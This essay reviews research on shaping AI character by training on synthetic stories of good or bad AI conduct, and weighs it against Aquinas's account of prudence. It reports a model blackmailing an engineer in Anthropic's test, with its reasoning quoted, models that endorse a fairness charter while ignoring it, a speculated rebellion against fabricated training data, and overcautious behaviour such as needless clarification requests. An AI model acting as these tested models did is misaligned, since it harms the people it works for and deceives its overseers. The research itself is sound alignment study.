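The 31% figure partly supports Keavney's prediction that models trained without rogue-AI stories would behave better. But the filter also removed much factual discussion, so fiction may not be the cause. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes filtering out "AI villain data" as one option for developers, but on these results adding good examples would work much better. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the AI in many of the good documents considers the harmful action and rejects it, while a model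 that has read nothing about AIs in such situations has no example of the temptation or of how to respond to it.

The benefit also persisted after ordinary post-training. When the prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, at 21%. A fault may be easier to train out of a model that has already learned clearly what the fault is.

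The test favoured the good documents, because for each question behind the figures above, the training data contained about 2,800 documents in which an AI does the right thing in a similar scenario. Tice and colleagues therefore also wrote questions without matching documents, and on those the rate fell from 40% to 6%. This suggests that the improvement doesn't depend on training with closely matched scenarios. But the questions still only asked the model to pick the better of two descriptions, which is very different from behaving well when it has access to an inbox and a reason to misuse it.

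### When the documents are all fiction

Tice and colleagues tried two collections that contained only stories, and both did much worse. One was out-of-copyright fiction rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The other had nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being whose name was an invented symbol, and these stories helped somewhat when the prompt told the model it was that being.

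The paper offers several explanations for why the stories were less successful than other documents. Stories spend many words on scenery, plot and other people. The good characters mostly faced everyday troubles, while the questions were about deception and seizing power, and a small model may be unable to generalise from one to the other. The successful documents were short, dense and almost entirely about what the AI did.

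The symbol stories came from Aaron Silverbook's project Hyperstition, with settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. The result made the team more doubtful that fiction is an efficient way to give a model a character. Plain, repetitive statements that these beings are always good seemed to work better, much as very small children like very simple plots. The team suspected that its stories needed even more repetition to work on a model, though they were already too repetitive for people to enjoy.

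If that is right, the features Nussbaum admires in a novel would make this kind of training less effective. She wants readers to meet details that nobody has marked as important, but here such details would only weaken the message. Anthropic's stories did improve its model's behaviour, but they had a narrator who explained the character's reasons, and the model was much more capable.

### OpenAI gets a different answer

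In March 2026 researchers at OpenAI tried the documents from Tice and colleagues on a stronger model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three versions of this model. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, another on 230,000 about AIs behaving badly, and the third on neither. All three then had the same reasoning training, which used reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

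On the multiple-choice questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together than in the earlier study. On more realistic tests, the order mostly disappeared. In conversation, the versions trained on good and bad documents usually behaved alike, and both did as well as or better than the version trained on neither. On one benchmark of difficult questions about human well-being, the version trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good ones. In tasks where the model could act, such as impossible coding problems that tempt it to cheat, all three versions had about the same average scores.

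OpenAI suggests that stories of either good or bad conduct may introduce the model to the subject, which later training can then build on. On this view, a story about a treacherous AI and one about a loyal AI teach much the same lesson, that loyalty is an issue. This would also explain why the model trained on bad examples improved so much in post-training.

The exception was a version of the blackmail scenario, where models trained on good documents behaved better than those trained on bad ones, and both behaved better than models trained on neither. Blackmail is also Anthropic's main test, so the two companies' results conflict less than the headlines suggest. Most of the disagreement is about whether the improvement extends beyond blackmail.

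### Why the results differ

The amount of text does not explain the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's results. OpenAI wonders whether 340 million tokens were too few, but Anthropic's largest collection was about the same size, and Anthropic saw a benefit from 14 million tokens.

The documents' content is a more plausible explanation. OpenAI's documents described many different AIs in scenarios about danger, while Anthropic's gave the model a detailed picture of one character, Claude, to identify with. Anthropic's stories also gave reasons, as did the documents from Tice and colleagues, which explained why the AI rejected the alternative. The difference may lie in how good the reasons were, or in whose they were. Even Anthropic's models did not fully take on the character. When Kutasov and colleagues asked a model what Claude believed, its answers fitted the constitution better than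 when they asked what it believed itself.

Later training probably matters as well. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct sums and working programs. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily later examples can undo what documents have taught. Its experiments take place in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models trained on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a charter, which gives work to the qualified crews that have had the least. The models then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, so the examples alone could not show whether the choice was made to be fair or to save money.

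In later tests where the fair option and the cheap option differed, the model chose the fair one 90% of the time. The examples had not shown which to prefer, so this preference came from the documents. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) changed so that the cheap option was chosen over the fair one, and the rate of fair choices fell to 13%. In conversation, this model's answers about the charter were still accurate, and they endorsed it about as readily as before.

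In another experiment, Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples with reinforcement learning. Some models quoted the charter in their reasoning and then picked the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether these models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them. Either way, a test of what these models know or say about the charter would have missed the problem.

Baines and colleagues also gave the model examples of only five of the charter's seven clauses. Documents about the whole charter raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in the larger model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain shrank when the documents described those two clauses without showing anybody following them. This suggests that descriptions of good conduct are not enough without examples of it. Anthropic found that examples of good actions are not enough without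 the reasons for them. The charter is an artificial case, and Baines and colleagues mostly ran each version once. They also expect that the big developers have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026), a Google DeepMind team reported mixed results from trying to give Gemini 3 Flash good traits. Training on example conversations worked reliably. Training on documents helped on most tests, but only after weeks of failure, and early models could list the traits without showing them. One problem was that the model writing the documents kept producing a scene in which somebody is annoyed with Gemini, then suddenly realises that it was right all along. The team thinks these scenes taught a muddled lesson, and it added instructions to avoid them and anything else that read like propaganda.

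Differences in testing may explain as much of the disagreement as differences in training. Training on documents works well when the test questions resemble the documents, and less well on long tasks with tools. The documents may also teach a model to recognise a test. OpenAI raises this concern about its own results. The concern is stronger for the blackmail scenario, which has been public since 2025, although Kutasov and colleagues chose models pretrained before it was published.

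This evidence makes it fairly clear that such documents can change a model's conduct, sometimes greatly, but much less clear that a developer can rely on the effect. The most favourable results come from a company testing its own product on a few scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues say that their tests cannot rule out other scenarios in which Claude would do harm.

### Would the model see through the stories?

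Some people worry that the method could go wrong in a more capable model. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues speculatively that a model good at recognising who wrote a text will notice that nothing else in its training data mentions these thousands of stories. It might then see itself as a character in a different story, such as *The Matrix*, whose hero rebels when he discovers that his world is fabricated.

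One reply is that nobody has evidence of this, and that developers can tell the model what the stories are for. Telling the model seems sensible and takes almost no effort. Another reply is that a model in the middle of pretraining has no settled point of view from which to resent anything, and that by the time it has one, it will have trained on many other kinds of synthetic documents. Anthropic's early stories were already plainly fiction, and a reader can learn from David Copperfield without thinking that he existed. The worry applies more to invented news reports and research papers, which present made-up events as fact.

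### Character and noticing

Nussbaum hopes that novels will help readers see what matters in a situation. Anthropic set out to correct a different failure. In a typical response that Kutasov and colleagues quote, a model about to threaten Kyle writes that using his affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but that its goal comes first. Like the pickpocket in the subway carriage, it had noticed the relevant fact and put it to bad use. After training on advice, the model gave more weight to what it could already see, and it considered the same option but rejected it as manipulative.

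Most of these stories show a model what sort of character it is supposed to be, and their narrators explain what matters, so the model gets little practice at working that out without help. Such training could make Claude less likely to blackmail Kyle without making it better at recognising that the woman going to Leeds will miss visiting hours.

Training a model on stories of good conduct could even make it worse at judging when a trait is called for. Google's team tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. The examples were all reasonable, but they covered only unclear requests, and the model began asking for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?" Google DeepMind describes this as a general hazard. If a developer's examples show a trait only in situations that call for it, the easiest thing for the model to learn is to show it all the time.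 A model trained on stories of tactful AIs may likewise become tactful with someone who urgently needs a plain answer.

A method closer to training perception has the model comment on texts that are not about AI. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections into about a tenth of a model's pretraining documents. Each reflection responds to the preceding text in light of a constitution that the researchers wrote for the purpose. They added reflections to every document that a classifier had marked as harmful and to a similar quantity of harmless ones, so the model also saw cases in which nothing was wrong.

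Models trained on these reflections from the beginning ranked truthfulness and justice highest among their values, while comparable models ranked learning and creativity highest. They also chose the risky action less often in unfamiliar dilemmas. Adding the same reflections only at the end of pretraining had neither effect, although it did make the models harder to trick into helping with harmful requests. Tice and colleagues, however, had found that documents added late could produce most of the benefit. The two studies used different material and tests, and both used small models, so it is still uncertain how early such training has to start.

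Minder and colleagues measured what their models valued and chose, but did not test whether the models had become better at picking out what matters in a cluttered text. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's advice examples teach this skill. The answer to the grid architect depends on details of his case, such as the earlier blackout and the season. A model trained on thousands of such answers might learn to look for details of that kind, or it might learn only to sound careful. Testing the model on Kilov and colleagues' cluttered cases before and after the training would help to show which it had learned.

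## Can stories supply the experience that prudence needs?

Besides noticing what matters and having a good character, a prudent person has to decide what to do about the case in front of her and then do it. A conversation most managers dread shows how much of this someone could learn from stories.

Helen runs an accounts office of eight people. Tom has worked for her for six years. His wife fell seriously ill in the spring, and since then he has missed three deadlines and sent a client the wrong figures. His colleague Priya has been staying late to correct his work and is getting tired of it. Company policy calls for a written warning after three missed deadlines. Helen has arranged to talk to Tom on Thursday.

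She knows that she should be honest with Tom and kind to him, be fair to Priya, and not pry into his wife's illness. But she can't work out from these principles whether to mention the wrong figures or his wife first, or what to do if he says that everything is fine. Kindness can also fail. If Tom is afraid for his job, an offer of lighter work may sound like the first step towards dismissal. In *Of Each Quasi-integral Part Of Prudence*, the part of the *Summa* on the components of prudence, Aquinas says that showing affection is usually a good way to win it, but that it fails if the other person is proud or suspects flattery. He calls the habit of checking for such circumstances "circumspection".

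### What Helen could bring to the meeting

Suppose Helen has read *Middlemarch*. After Casaubon learns that his heart may kill him, his wife Dorothea joins him in the garden and puts her arm through his, but he keeps his hands behind his back. Readers know he does this because he dreads her pity, but Dorothea doesn't. If Tom answers Helen's first kind sentence stiffly, she might remember this scene and talk about the work for a while instead of offering more sympathy.

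Now suppose she has also had four conversations like this one. In the first, years ago, she told a man to take all the time he needed. He thought she meant the office could manage without him, and resigned. She has since learned that she talks too much when other people go quiet, and that in these meetings she makes promises she can't keep in a busy month. She could not have learned this from a novel, because it is about her. Tom has also seen how she treated the others, so he has some reason to trust her or not to.

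A language model is trained on thousands of such scenes, which may come from novels, management handbooks, and posts by people whose employers treated them well or badly while somebody at home was ill. It can draft an opening sentence, warn Helen about the offer of lighter work, and play Tom so that she can practise. Its training data covers far more of these conversations than she has come across. But its only information about Tom is what she types, and it has never had to work alongside anyone after a meeting went wrong.

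### The case for learning from stories

Aquinas thought that people reach a sound view of practical matters either by discovering it themselves, which takes shrewdness, or by learning it from others, which takes docility. He tells learners to apply their minds "carefully, frequently and reverently" to what the learned teach. People can evidently learn from books in this way too, since Aquinas learned much of what he says about prudence from Aristotle, who had died nearly 1,600 years earlier.

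However, the teachers he has in mind are experienced people who understand what is worth aiming at. A good manager who wrote a memoir would qualify. A novelist may never have managed anybody, so George Eliot can teach Helen only if Eliot understood pride and pity, which doesn't require experience as a manager.

Another argument is that one person's life provides too little variety of experience. Suppose one employee in ten would hear an offer of lighter work as a threat. A manager who has made the offer to five employees has a 59% chance of never having met such an employee, and she may conclude that the offer is always safe. A few dozen accounts of other people's meetings would probably include one who felt threatened. Aquinas wanted experience to show what generally happens, and five cases are too few for that.

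Novels only partly solve this problem, because stories show what can happen better than how often it happens. Novelists prefer to write about unusual people, so after reading a lot of fiction, Helen would know that some people hate pity but could easily overestimate how many do. A model's training data may be skewed in a similar way, since people are probably more likely to write about a boss who behaved outrageously than about a decent one.

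Fiction also reveals motives that people hide. At the start of Tolstoy's *The Death of Ivan Ilyich*, Ivan's colleagues hear that he has died and immediately think about the promotions that will follow. If Helen's colleagues are wondering who will get Tom's clients, they won't tell her. She may not have admitted to herself that Tom's resignation would solve her problem. Currie would ask how Tolstoy knew that people think like this, but in this case Helen can check by examining her own thoughts.

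Aquinas's advice about memory also favours stories. He recommends linking what we want to remember to a striking image, because we easily forget abstract ideas that aren't tied to something concrete. On Thursday, Helen is more likely to remember Casaubon's hands behind his back than a handbook paragraph about respecting people's dignity.

### An author has already chosen the details

A novelist can point out the details that matter, as George Eliot does when she tells her readers where Casaubon put his hands. Helen has to notice for herself that Tom keeps looking at the clock, and work out that he does so because the pharmacy shuts at six.

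This limits what novels can do for Helen but doesn't make them useless. She spends forty hours a week in an office where nobody has sorted the details for her, and there she can practise noticing what novels have taught her to look for. The difficulty is greater for a model that works only with text. Authors chose the details in its training data, and Helen chooses what to type. If she doesn't mention Priya, the model cannot detect that Priya is doing two jobs.

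It can still ask who has been covering for Tom. Spotting missing information is one of the skills Kilov and colleagues tested. A model working as an agent with access to the office's files might also notice that somebody keeps editing Tom's spreadsheets at eleven at night. It would have picked out that detail without help, but from the files rather than from a story.

### The reader decides nothing

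Aquinas discusses whether people can lose prudence by forgetting, given that experience is made of memories. He answers, in New Advent's text, that the experience prudence requires comes "not from memory alone, but also from the practice of commanding aright". This is the clearest indication in his treatise that stories would not be enough. They can add to a reader's memories, but they don't give her practice in making decisions and carrying them out.

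Mares reports in *Can AI be a tool for virtue?* that the philosopher Angela Knobel made a similar point about writing at a conference in Rome in March 2026. Nobody learns to write only by reading. A teacher has students write something, shows them where it falls short, and asks them to do it again.

Readers also face no consequences. If Helen handles Thursday badly, she will still have to see Tom on Friday, and knowing this may make her too soft or too brisk. She can learn how she behaves under that pressure only by facing it. But she can get some practice at choosing her words and responding to answers by rehearsing with a friend or a model playing Tom, although nothing depends on the result.

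A model learning to predict a story doesn't make any decisions either. In reinforcement learning, however, it makes its own attempts and is scored on them, which is a kind of practice. A low score probably changes a model's later behaviour more reliably than embarrassment changes a manager's. So this objection applies to training on stories but not to everything developers do. The choice of grader also matters, since a grader might approve of a speech that would have made Tom walk out.

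### Nobody corrects a misreading

A reader may decide that Casaubon is simply a cold man, skim the passages where the narrator says otherwise, and finish the book without learning that she was wrong. But if Helen misjudges Tom, he can tell her so.

Experience corrects people better than books do only when they learn how things turned out, and often they don't. The man who resigned might have said only that he had found a job nearer home, and Helen would have gone on telling people to take all the time they needed. A manager can repeat a mistake for thirty years and count it as experience. Readers also have one advantage, because they can discuss a scene with others who have read the same words, whereas nobody else was in the room with Helen and Tom.

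Pretraining adjusts a model after every prediction, so the model gets far more correction than any reader does. But each adjustment moves its predictions closer to what the author wrote, which may not match what people are like.

### Wanting the right thing

Aquinas thought that a bad man could be an excellent craftsman but could not be prudent. His reason, given in *Whether there can be intellectual without moral virtue?* (CCEL), is that people may know they should do no evil, but in a particular case a passion can make whatever they want look good.

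Suppose Helen is exhausted, the client is threatening to leave, and it would be convenient if Tom went. She may sincerely come to believe that he needs to be at home with his wife. She still remembers all her principles, but she now sees the case as someone who wants Tom gone would see it. Aquinas quotes Aristotle's remark that "such a man is, such does the end seem to him".

This shows that neither stories nor experience is enough for prudence. A manager who has held forty of these meetings, always to protect herself from complaints, will have become very good at that, which is not the same as being prudent. Tolstoy might even help Helen more than a fifth meeting would, if she is willing to recognise her own convenient thought in Ivan's colleagues.

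Aquinas says that people need moral virtue partly to stop their passions from spoiling their judgment. A model doesn't get tired or dread an angry client, but a goal in its prompt can have much the same effect as a passion, as it did in Anthropic's blackmail test. Training on stories made the blackmail less common, so stories can change what a model pursues. Whether that gives it anything like right desire depends on what desire is.

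Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, takes the Aristotelian view that feelings are part of moral perception. People see that someone's suffering matters partly because that suffering can pain them. On this view, a model without feelings could describe Tom's situation accurately and still not see it as a morally educated person does. Yang rejects another common objection, that designers choose an artificial agent's ultimate goals for it. Aristotle held that people don't choose their final end either, and deliberate only about how to reach it.

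In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) rely on the political philosopher John Rawls, for whom a person is someone capable of a sense of justice and of a conception of the good. They argue that a system could have both capacities without feeling anything, because neither requires experiences that feel good or bad. If they are right, an artificial system could be committed to treating Priya fairly even if it felt nothing about her.

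But they don't think that current systems have these capacities, or that future ones will develop them unless somebody deliberately builds them in. They also say the capacities must last a whole life, which is a demanding condition for today's models. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), these models can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints instead of one stable one. For example, the model that helps Helen support Tom might help another manager push him out if prompted differently.

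### Carrying out the decision

By Wednesday night Helen has thought it through and decided to tell Tom plainly about the errors and take over two of his clients herself until Christmas, so that Priya can go home on time. On Thursday Tom comes in looking dreadful, and Helen asks about his weekend but says nothing about the errors. Her judgment was sound, but she has failed at what Aquinas calls command, the chief act of prudence. Aquinas repeats Aristotle's advice to deliberate slowly and then act quickly on the result.

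Someone who reads *Middlemarch* can judge that Dorothea should leave Casaubon alone for an hour, but can't act on that judgment. This means stories can't fully replace experience for human beings, though they may still prepare readers for it, because readers can practise command in their own lives. Even readers with no authority over anyone else can do this, since Aquinas says that by prudence people command themselves as well as others.

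A model that only answers Helen's questions can only advise her. If she gave an agent access to her email and the work schedule, it could move Tom's clients and write to tell him. For Aquinas, acting on her instructions would not by itself rule out prudence. He says that even a slave can have prudence, because a rational being governs himself to some extent. The dispute is about whether a model governs itself in this sense or only carries out a process.

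### Catholic responses in 2026

The Rome conference took place at the Angelicum, a university named after Aquinas. Mares reports that the audience laughed when Father Jean Gové, who coordinates a Vatican research group on AI, read out Anthropic's hope that Claude will be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent". Gové complained that the company doesn't define the good, rank different goods, or say what good actions are ultimately for in its constitution. Still, he hoped that the constitution made Claude "a safer tool".

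Father Alejandro Crosthwaite, who teaches social sciences there, rejected the idea of a virtuous machine. "Virtue is not correct output," he said. He described virtue as right reason in an agent who determines his own actions. He denied that a language model deliberates, has a will or grasps anything as good.

Suppose two managers say the same considerate words to Tom, one because she cares about him and the other because she fears a lawsuit. Crosthwaite is right that only the first is virtuous, at least as Aquinas uses the word. But their behaviour should eventually differ. If the company's lawyer says there is no risk of a lawsuit, the frightened manager no longer has a reason to be considerate. So researchers can test part of Crosthwaite's claim by checking whether a model still behaves well once the incentives change. Baines and colleagues ran a test of this kind in an invented trading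 world, and in one version the model mostly stopped being fair while still endorsing the rules of fairness. The rest of Crosthwaite's claim is about what a will is, which no test of behaviour could settle.

Michael Pakaluk, a professor at the Catholic University of America, claims in *Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI doesn't model the world but "models the speech of those who are engaged in such projects of modeling". Applied to Helen's case, this means a model has learned what people write about difficult meetings but nothing from the meetings themselves.

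This is a real limit, but what people write depends partly on what happened to them, so a model that predicts their writing well has to learn a good deal about what happens in such meetings. It will miss whatever people seldom write down, such as the many times when a manager said nothing and the problem passed. Helen also learned about Casaubon from somebody else's words, but unlike the model, she can compare him with people she has met.

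Pakaluk's main subject is what happens when people discover that they have contradicted themselves about something important. His example is a Protestant who believes that Scripture alone is the rule of faith, until a friend points out that Scripture doesn't say so. The Protestant may refuse to think about it, defer to people he admires, or spend months working out whether his friend is right, and his choice will affect his character. Helen could face a similar contradiction. She thinks of herself as a fair manager, but Priya tells her that her generosity to Tom has taken up Priya's evenings. Helen might be ashamed and change. Pakaluk says that facing such a contradiction is nothing like giving a model more training, because a model has no community in which it could be ashamed and no life story for the contradiction to disrupt.

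Some of his evidence is weak. He observes that a user can get a model to assert a contradiction, but a logic teacher can get a student to do the same as an exercise. He says AI exists in "discrete sessions", but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe agents that keep memories across long tasks, though having stored notes is not the same as having a life. Amanda Askell, the main author of Claude's constitution, tells Valentine in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2026) that she has felt bad that Claude can't remember any of their conversations. Helen, by contrast, still remembers the man who resigned, which is part of why she will be careful on Thursday.

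In *Verdad, prudencia y mediación técnica* (2026), Peirats and Arteaga of the Catholic University of Valencia give AI a larger role than Crosthwaite or Pakaluk does. They go through Aquinas's acts of prudence one at a time. They think AI can be very useful in deliberation, where it can find options and connections that people would miss. They call it superhuman at *synesis*, Aquinas's name for judging well by ordinary rules, but say it lacks *gnome*, the ability to judge when a case calls for departing from those rules. They reserve command for human beings, because a machine has no will and doesn't answer for what it does.

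Peirats and Arteaga give the example of a charity whose software recommends refusing to help a family because it estimates an 80% chance that the help will fail. The person in charge meets the family, discovers that neighbours are supporting them or that they want to change, and decides to help. Peirats and Arteaga present this as human insight into an exception, but the person also had information that the software lacked. For a fair comparison, researchers would give a capable model the same information and see whether it still recommended refusal.

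They argue that machines cannot command in the moral sense and that people should not let machines decide. The second claim could be true even if the first were false. They compare relying on AI for judgment to relying on satellite navigation, which weakens people's sense of direction, and recommend using AI as an opponent that forces people to improve their arguments. Aquinas's remark about practice supports this advice. If Helen reads out a script that a model wrote, Thursday may go well, but she will have learned less for next time. She would do better to write her own plan and ask the model what is wrong with it.

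### The best case for the models

Seth Lazar, who wrote *Artificial Persons* with Howells-Whitaker and is also a co-author of Kilov et al., makes the strongest published case that language models already have part of what prudence requires. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he calls this part "normative competence", the ability "to recognize, understand, and act on reasons". He divides it into analytical competence, which is knowing which actions the reasons support, and practical competence, which is being disposed to take them.

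He used to think research on machine ethics was mostly a waste of time. In his view, AI systems before about 2022 were nowhere near having the moral perception that even basic moral skill requires. Now he thinks the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human being. Anyone who doubts this can describe a dilemma to one of them and compare its answer with what most people would say. He adds that models clearly acquire some deep moral understanding just by learning to predict text from the internet. If so, a system with no life experience can learn a good deal from other people's accounts of their lives.

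Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2023) had already claimed that some language models had a degree of "artificial wisdom". Lazar's argument is more convincing because he separates judging from acting and can point to much better models. It also answers the doubt of Groff and Symons (2023), who chose Aristotle's account of virtue to examine the limits of AI because full moral virtue resists a straightforward algorithm. Nobody writes a language model's moral judgments into it as rules. Lazar thinks agents will face far too many kinds of situation for any list of rules to cover, and Aquinas gives a similar reason why people need prudence.

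But he doesn't know how much of a model's moral understanding comes from pretraining and how much from later training, which includes a lot of explicit moral instruction, so he can't say what stories contributed. He also admits that his group has mostly studied analytical competence, and that people who want to behave better don't usually start by getting a doctorate in moral philosophy. A plan on his laboratory's website, MINT's *lab overview*, describes a gap between "knowing" and "doing". Models reason well when asked, but the plan treats noticing moral features unprompted in new situations as work still to be done.

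One of his group's findings supports Peirats and Arteaga. Models trained to follow rules also tend to insist that their users follow rules, even absurd or unjust ones. If Helen asks such a model about Tom, it may tell her to issue the written warning because policy requires it. *Gnome* lets a person recognise that a policy written for careless employees doesn't suit a man whose wife is seriously ill. The model's failure to recognise this may come from its training, though, rather than from the nature of language models. When Lazar asked for help in finding people who wanted to get around unjust rules, OpenAI's Codex refused, while Claude hesitated and explained its concerns, then accepted his answers to them.

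Other philosophers argue that artificial agents could be responsible for what they do. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an agent could act, possess moral concepts and respond to moral reasons without being conscious. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that an AI system can be accountable if its commitment to the relevant norms is strong enough, and that researchers could test whether it is. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives a secular reply to such claims. He holds that responsibility requires an agent who makes commitments and regards its actions as its own, whereas a language model only turns inputs into probable outputs.

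Keshet's description of the mechanism is accurate, but it doesn't settle the question, because a description of Helen's neurons wouldn't include commitments either. Fleig-Goldstein's proposal is more useful because it gives researchers something to look for. Even if a model passed his test, Tom might reasonably want to hear about his job from somebody who will be in the office on Friday.

Lazar could agree with Peirats and Arteaga about most of what Helen does before the meeting. She can ask a model what she has overlooked, have it play Tom, and let it criticise her plan. They would disagree more if she asked it to decide about the warning and send Tom the letter. Peirats and Arteaga would object however good the letter was. Lazar's view allows her to delegate the decision to a model with enough practical competence, but he has not yet shown that any model has it.
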